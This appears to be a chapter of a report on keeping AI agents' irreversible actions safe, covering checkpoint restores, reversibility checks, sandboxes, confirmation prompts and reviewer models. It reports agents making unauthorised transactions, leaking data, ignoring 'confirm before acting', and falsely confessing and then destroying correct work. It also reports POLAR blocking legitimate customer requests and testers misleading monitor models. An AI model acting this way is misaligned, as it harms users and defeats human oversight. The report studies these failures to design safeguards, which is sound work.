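Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent itself, including its conversation so far, so that it can continue after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse actions the agent has taken elsewhere, such as a bank transfer. If an agent saves a checkpoint, sends Bob $500 and then crashes, it resumes from the checkpoint with no record of having paid him.

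An ordinary program in this position would resend the request with the same reference number, and the bank would recognise the duplicate. A language model writes the request afresh and may invent a new reference number. The bank then treats it as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. This result is consistent with any true rate of double payment above about 74% in this one scenario.

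Zheng and colleagues also looked at 12 widely used agent frameworks and tools and found that none ensured that an action happens exactly once. Users of several had reported repeated emails or charges.

One remedy is for the harness to create the reference number, so that the model can't change it. UndoBench's harness calculates the number from the task and the details of the call, so an identical call gets the same number even after a restart. But if the restored agent words the payment note differently, the number changes and the bank pays again. A user who really wants two identical $50 gift cards will get only one, because the second purchase has the same number as the first and the shop ignores it.

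Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent repeated a payment, it would get the recorded answer and no money would move. If it tried to pay someone else, the software would stop and require an explicit decision to start a new branch. The researchers have not built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) specifies how a resumed run should behave, measures five frameworks against that specification and supplies a repair.

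Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. A manager's permission to delete one customer's record might then cover a second deletion. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse, while one that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted both attempts.

### Refusing actions with no way back

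A system can also check that an action can be undone before allowing it, as *POLAR* does. It relies on a manually written list of which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and scores each step from 0 to 1, with deductions for losses such as a cancellation fee. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.8. POLAR never carries out the reversal, so a high score is only a prediction that the change can be undone.

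The designers tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom customer service tasks. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models lost 0.07 and 0.12. Those two also lost more than 0.2 on retail tasks. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for.

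Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. When the designers removed nearly all the undo paths, so that POLAR refused almost every change, one of the weaker models gained 0.087 on airline tasks. It gained 0.080 with the full version. Perhaps that model made so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all changes raised its score. The test also measured only task scores, not how many harmful actions POLAR prevented.

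### Leaving the sandbox

An agent in Codex's default sandbox can't book a flight, because it has no network access. If the traveller allows access only to the airline's website, the agent still can't delete her photos or buy eggs, but it can buy a ticket for the wrong date. A sandbox protects much better against damage unrelated to the task than against errors in the task itself.

People are also tempted to remove protections that get in the way of their work. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's full-access setting combines the danger-full-access mode with a policy of never asking for approval, so a programmer who is tired of interruptions can lose both the sandbox and the approval requests at once. The home-folder deletions of July 2026 mostly happened to people who had given Codex full access. OpenAI also offers a middle setting, in which the agent works freely inside the sandbox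 and asks only when it needs to go beyond it.

For a recurring exception, a user can write a rule that lets commands that start with particular text run outside the sandbox. A narrow rule exposes much less than full access, but a rule that allows every command starting with "git" also allows the ones that erase a project's history. A company can also remove full access from the permitted modes, as OpenAI has done for its own staff.

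Rollback can also undo other people's work. STRATUS prevents its own agents from making changes at the same time, but its method doesn't stop a human engineer from adjusting a setting during a repair attempt. If the attempt then fails, restoring the old state could erase her adjustment, much as restoring a saved file erased later edits in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Checking for later changes before restoring, as they did, would protect her work but leave the failed repair in place.

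Restoring a saved state cannot undo a disclosure, such as an agent typing a passport number into the wrong website. The disclosure can only be prevented, for example by making the file with the number unreadable to the agent or by blocking the website. Neither measure works when an airline needs the number, because the agent must be able to read it and send it to the airline's site. Staging can delay payment until everything else is ready, but the agent eventually has to pay, and rollback cannot recover the money spent on a non-refundable fare.

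## Asking the user before acting

An agent that books travel can avoid some costly mistakes by asking the traveller before it pays. A confirmation step requires the agent to get approval before a specified action. It prevents a wrong booking only if it comes before the payment and the traveller notices the mistake. Agents now pause fairly reliably, but people often approve requests they should have refused.

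### Who decides when the agent asks

The company that makes the model usually writes the basic policy. OpenAI trains its models to follow one policy for high-risk actions across all its products and another that developers can adapt. It puts the confirmation policy in the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation, so it can change the policy without retraining.

*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes Operator's first policy from instructions that the researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. The agent had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps like adding an item to a cart. When booking a flight, it would therefore ask once, after filling in the passenger form and before paying. OpenAI also had Operator refuse some tasks, such as buying stocks, and pause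 on email sites whenever the user left the page.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish three reasons an agent may need to stop: missing information, an earlier step whose result is uncertain, and a serious commitment that the user hasn't authorised. If the traveller said "next Friday", the agent should ask which date she means. If the payment page froze, it should check once whether the booking exists, and hand over to her if it still can't tell. It should ask for approval only when it knows what she wants and is about to commit her money.

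Either the model or the harness can enforce the pause. Operator's model had to decide when to stop and ask. In Codex, when a command needs to leave the sandbox, the harness blocks it until a person or a reviewing model approves it (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). The harness is the safer choice, because a model can ignore its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

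However, the harness has to recognise which actions need approval. When an agent works from screenshots, paying for a ticket and turning to the next page are both clicks. Named tools are easier to classify, but mistakes still happen. Yan had a language model classify tools by their consequences, then simulated rules that banned one category at a time. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the others.

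### When a question is worth the interruption

Let E be the expected loss from an action when the agent doesn't ask, as calculated earlier for the flight bookings. Asking costs the user c in attention and catches a share q of the errors, so the total expected cost becomes c + (1 − q)E. This is lower than E when

qE > c

Suppose the traveller catches half of the wrong dates at the confirmation step, and reading the question costs her 50 cents' worth of attention.

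| Booking | Expected loss without asking | Loss prevented by asking | Worth 50 cents? | Lowest q that justifies asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable, and she usually notices errors in time | $0.89 | $0.45 | No | 56% |
| Non-refundable | $8.00 | $4.00 | Yes | 6% |

The calculation for the refundable ticket assumes that the question catches a typical mix of errors. If it catches only errors she would have spotted later in the airline's email, it saves her the $5 effort of cancelling in 1% of bookings, an average of 5 cents per booking. If it catches all the errors she would otherwise have missed, plus enough others to make up half of all errors, it saves 84 cents per booking and is worth asking. The question should therefore draw attention to whatever she is least likely to check afterwards.

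### How reliably agents ask

The five most serious errors in OpenAI's first tests of Operator, before it added safeguards, were an email to the wrong person, two batches of email labels removed by mistake, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

The 92% confirmation rate that OpenAI reported for Operator in January 2025 came from a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. In an addendum to another system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that a newer version in May 2025 reached 94% and asked before every financial transaction in the test. Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs between the two reports.

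OpenAI also said that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, but it didn't explain how it calculated this. If Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time, users would have had to stop 98% of the mistakes it asked about to get that reduction. The figure makes more sense if OpenAI assumed that asking nearly always prevents the mistake.

The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 gives Sol a score of 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. If these are shares of cases, Sol skips about one in 50 required confirmations before financial transactions and one in 14 overall. The scores have hardly changed between models. The seven models in OpenAI's table, starting with GPT-5.2, all have general scores between 0.91 and 0.94.

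### Workplace tests with and without a policy

The GPT-6 Astra card measures bad outcomes instead of questions asked. OpenAI ran four models in its simulated workplaces, first without the confirmation policy and then with it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned outcomes in each category, in the same order.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
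| Any misaligned outcome | 19.7 → 7.2 | 13.5 → 5.7 | 18.8 → 8.0 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 33.5 → 5.3 | 24.6 → 4.6 | 38.0 → 7.4 | 6.8 → 4.3 |
| Data disclosure | 15.4 → 8.5 | 9.6 → 4.6 | 14.1 → 8.8 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.9 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Weakened security | 7.3 → 2.1 | 4.7 → 0.3 | 8.1 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
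| Unauthorised outside message | 15.6 → 7.3 | 10.6 → 6.6 | 12.9 → 8.4 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths, and Astra's by just over a third from a much lower starting point. It narrowed the gap between the two models on transactions from 31 points to three. A company that can't switch to the newer model can therefore get much of the benefit for purchases by giving the older one clear instructions about when to ask.

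Astra's data disclosures didn't fall at all, and Sol's fell much less than its transactions did. One plausible reason is that an agent asks the user only when it recognises that it should. A payment is easy to recognise, but an agent can attach a spreadsheet without noticing that one tab lists everyone's salary.

These rates are higher than a customer should expect, as in other tests with planted hazards. Astra's advantage also varies by test. Without the policy, its overall rate in the table is 82% lower than Sol's, while OpenAI claims on Astra's launch page that it had 89% fewer unintended outcomes on an internal benchmark OpenAI used during training.

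### When the user is wrong

Confirmation steps rely on the user knowing better than the agent, but sometimes the user is mistaken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 365 tasks in which the agent's work is already correct, but the agent is falsely accused of having caused a problem with it. The agent can't access the system that holds the facts needed to check the accusation, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

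In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a certificate setting for a fault on a website. The setting is correct, there is no replacement, and deleting it would take the site off its secure connection. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged these constraints and deleted the setting anyway. The researchers measured the damage by replaying 60 connections to the site, all of which fail without the setting.

The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and made the change, while stronger ones more often found the evidence supporting the existing work but damaged it anyway.

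Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The second was a gate in the harness that blocked irreversible calls until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The third used the same gate, but only when a detector found signs that the agent was giving in to a false accusation.

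| Safeguard | Runs with a false confession | Runs that damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible calls | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate with a detector | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The gate on irreversible calls cut the damage by about 72%, but it left more false confessions than the other two safeguards. This is expected, because the gate controls the agent's changes to the files but not what it tells the user. An agent that falsely confesses can still mislead the user into making the damaging change herself.

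The written rule cut the damage by 69% without blocking any tools, close enough to the gates' reduction that a company might reasonably start with the rule. A second confirmation also offers little protection if the person confirming is the one who made the false accusation, because she already believes the work is broken. Mao and colleagues tested only false accusations, so their results can't show how often the safeguards would delay a needed repair.

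### People approve without reading

Asking before every action gives little protection if the user clicks "approve" out of habit. Anthropic has published the most data on this, from its coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

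A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a careful user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

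If the traveller were as inattentive as these testers, asking her about the non-refundable ticket would be worth $1.36 early in a session and $0.40 after 50 prompts. The question costs 50 cents of her attention, so by then it would no longer be worth asking, even though a wrong ticket still costs her $400.

Real users may do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The fall over time could also partly reflect differences between people, if those who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic system, which is another reason to repeat it independently. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a strong safeguard.

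*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier computer security studies in which few people paid attention to the permission screens on their phones, and many accepted consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that time and fatigue affect how closely software practitioners watch their agents.

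Tired users may also switch the questions off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do, and some reports involved both. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the file contains.

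### Fewer questions, or one question for several actions

If too many prompts wear people out, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. Operator's rule about carts reduced the number of prompts, and so does a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

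Asking less often may not make people more careful in the short term. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked about every action. Another was asked about only ten, picked by a model, which included all seven unrequested ones. The first group approved 40% of the unrequested actions, and the second approved 46%.

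The sessions averaged about 11 minutes in total, so fatigue had little time to build up. Some participants may also have wanted the extra help. Each group approved between 84% and 100% of the prompts to let the agent call the airport and confirm the flight, and approving that request was hardly careless.

A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Counting the actions that their "never" rules blocked, this group stopped 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on each action individually. Yan added extra participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed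 slightly.

Batching related actions into one question looks more promising than asking about each one separately. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may read plans more closely, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

The rule for when to ask also supports batching. One refundable booking with an expected loss of $0.89 doesn't justify a 50-cent question. If a flight, a hotel and a car have similar costs, the three bookings have a combined expected loss of $2.67. One question about the whole trip is worthwhile if it catches at least 19% of the errors, assuming it still takes only 50 cents' worth of attention to read. The harness should ask again if the agent later departs from the plan, because otherwise approval for a refundable hotel could cover a non-refundable one.

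### Showing the consequence

A traveller can't catch a wrong date from a prompt that only reads "Submit form?" Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters by having 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asked to send that file to the auditor, and nothing in the request itself looked wrong.

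Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt contains | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

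In the example, the last version quotes the user's restriction, states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and links to the steps that prove this. Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first version and the last, and most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, they were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher).

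For the flight, such a prompt could read: "You asked for 3 June. This buys a non-refundable ticket for 4 June, for $400." The harness should take the ticket details from the airline's payment page, because an agent that has misread the date will repeat the error if it writes the prompt itself.

Better prompts take longer to read, about 33 seconds instead of 16. If the traveller values her time at $30 an hour, that raises the cost of asking from 14 cents to 28 cents. The extra 14 cents is worth paying when the booking is non-refundable, because raising the catch rate from 45% to 76% would prevent another $2.47 of expected loss.

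These catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the volunteers knew their task was to approve or refuse requests, and half of the requests were bad. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands for every dangerous one has much less reason to stay alert, which may explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly.

### A second model as the reviewer

Instead of asking the user, the harness can send a request to a second model. Claude Code's auto mode works like this:

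1. Tools that can't change anything run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder.
2. A fast classifier checks the remaining actions and flags anything that might be dangerous.
3. A slower check examines each flagged action and decides whether to block it.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the user back in.

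The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to allow a bad action.

Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, while the testers refused 143. Auto mode had let through only six of the commands they refused. Asking people about every command as well would therefore have raised the total only to 943, and would have interrupted them each time.

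Auto mode did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

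In the same evaluation, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the reviewer would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. That ratio would be poor if each block meant asking a person a question, but an agent whose harmless action is blocked usually only has to try another way.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks actions that need to leave Codex's sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user faced three questions instead of 720. In tests, Auto-review rejected 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

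Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have sent back. The reviewer also never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't protect the files there. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode may be worse for anyone who actually checks each action carefully.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

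For the flight booking, a reviewing model could check the date on the payment page against the traveller's request without taking any of her time. But it couldn't detect that she would hate a 6 a.m. departure if she had never mentioned it. According to OpenAI, Codex still asks the user, rather than the reviewer, for access to applications on the user's computer.

### Counting unnecessary questions

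Testers should count an unnecessary question as a failure, though usually a mild one, and report it separately from failures to ask. A question is unnecessary if the user has already answered it, or if the loss it could prevent matters less than the attention it takes. If a test measures only whether an agent asked when it should, an agent that asks before every click would get a perfect score, even though its user would soon stop reading the questions.

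Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured both safety and usability in a preliminary test of 144 scenarios with seven model families. When software enforced the pauses, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while usability on authorised tasks ranged from 75% to 92%. Developers can adjust this balance, and the right setting depends on how much the user could lose. An agent that handles house deposits can reasonably interrupt its user far more often than one that orders groceries.

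Unnecessary refusals can also harm users. A traveller who rejects a correct booking may find that the fare has gone up when she tries again. Even with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers turned down 14% of legitimate requests. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people kept refusing at the same rates, they would reject about 18 legitimate requests for every unsafe one.

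Extra questions also make users less attentive to the important ones. Suppose two travel-booking agents both ask before 98% of payments, so both score 0.98 for confirming transactions. The first asks one question per booking, while the second asks 12, including questions about seats, cookies and whether to continue to the next page. A user booking five trips in one sitting would face five questions from the first agent and 60 from the second. If the user's attention fell as the testers' did, they would be about three times as likely to catch a wrong date on the last booking with the first agent as with the second.
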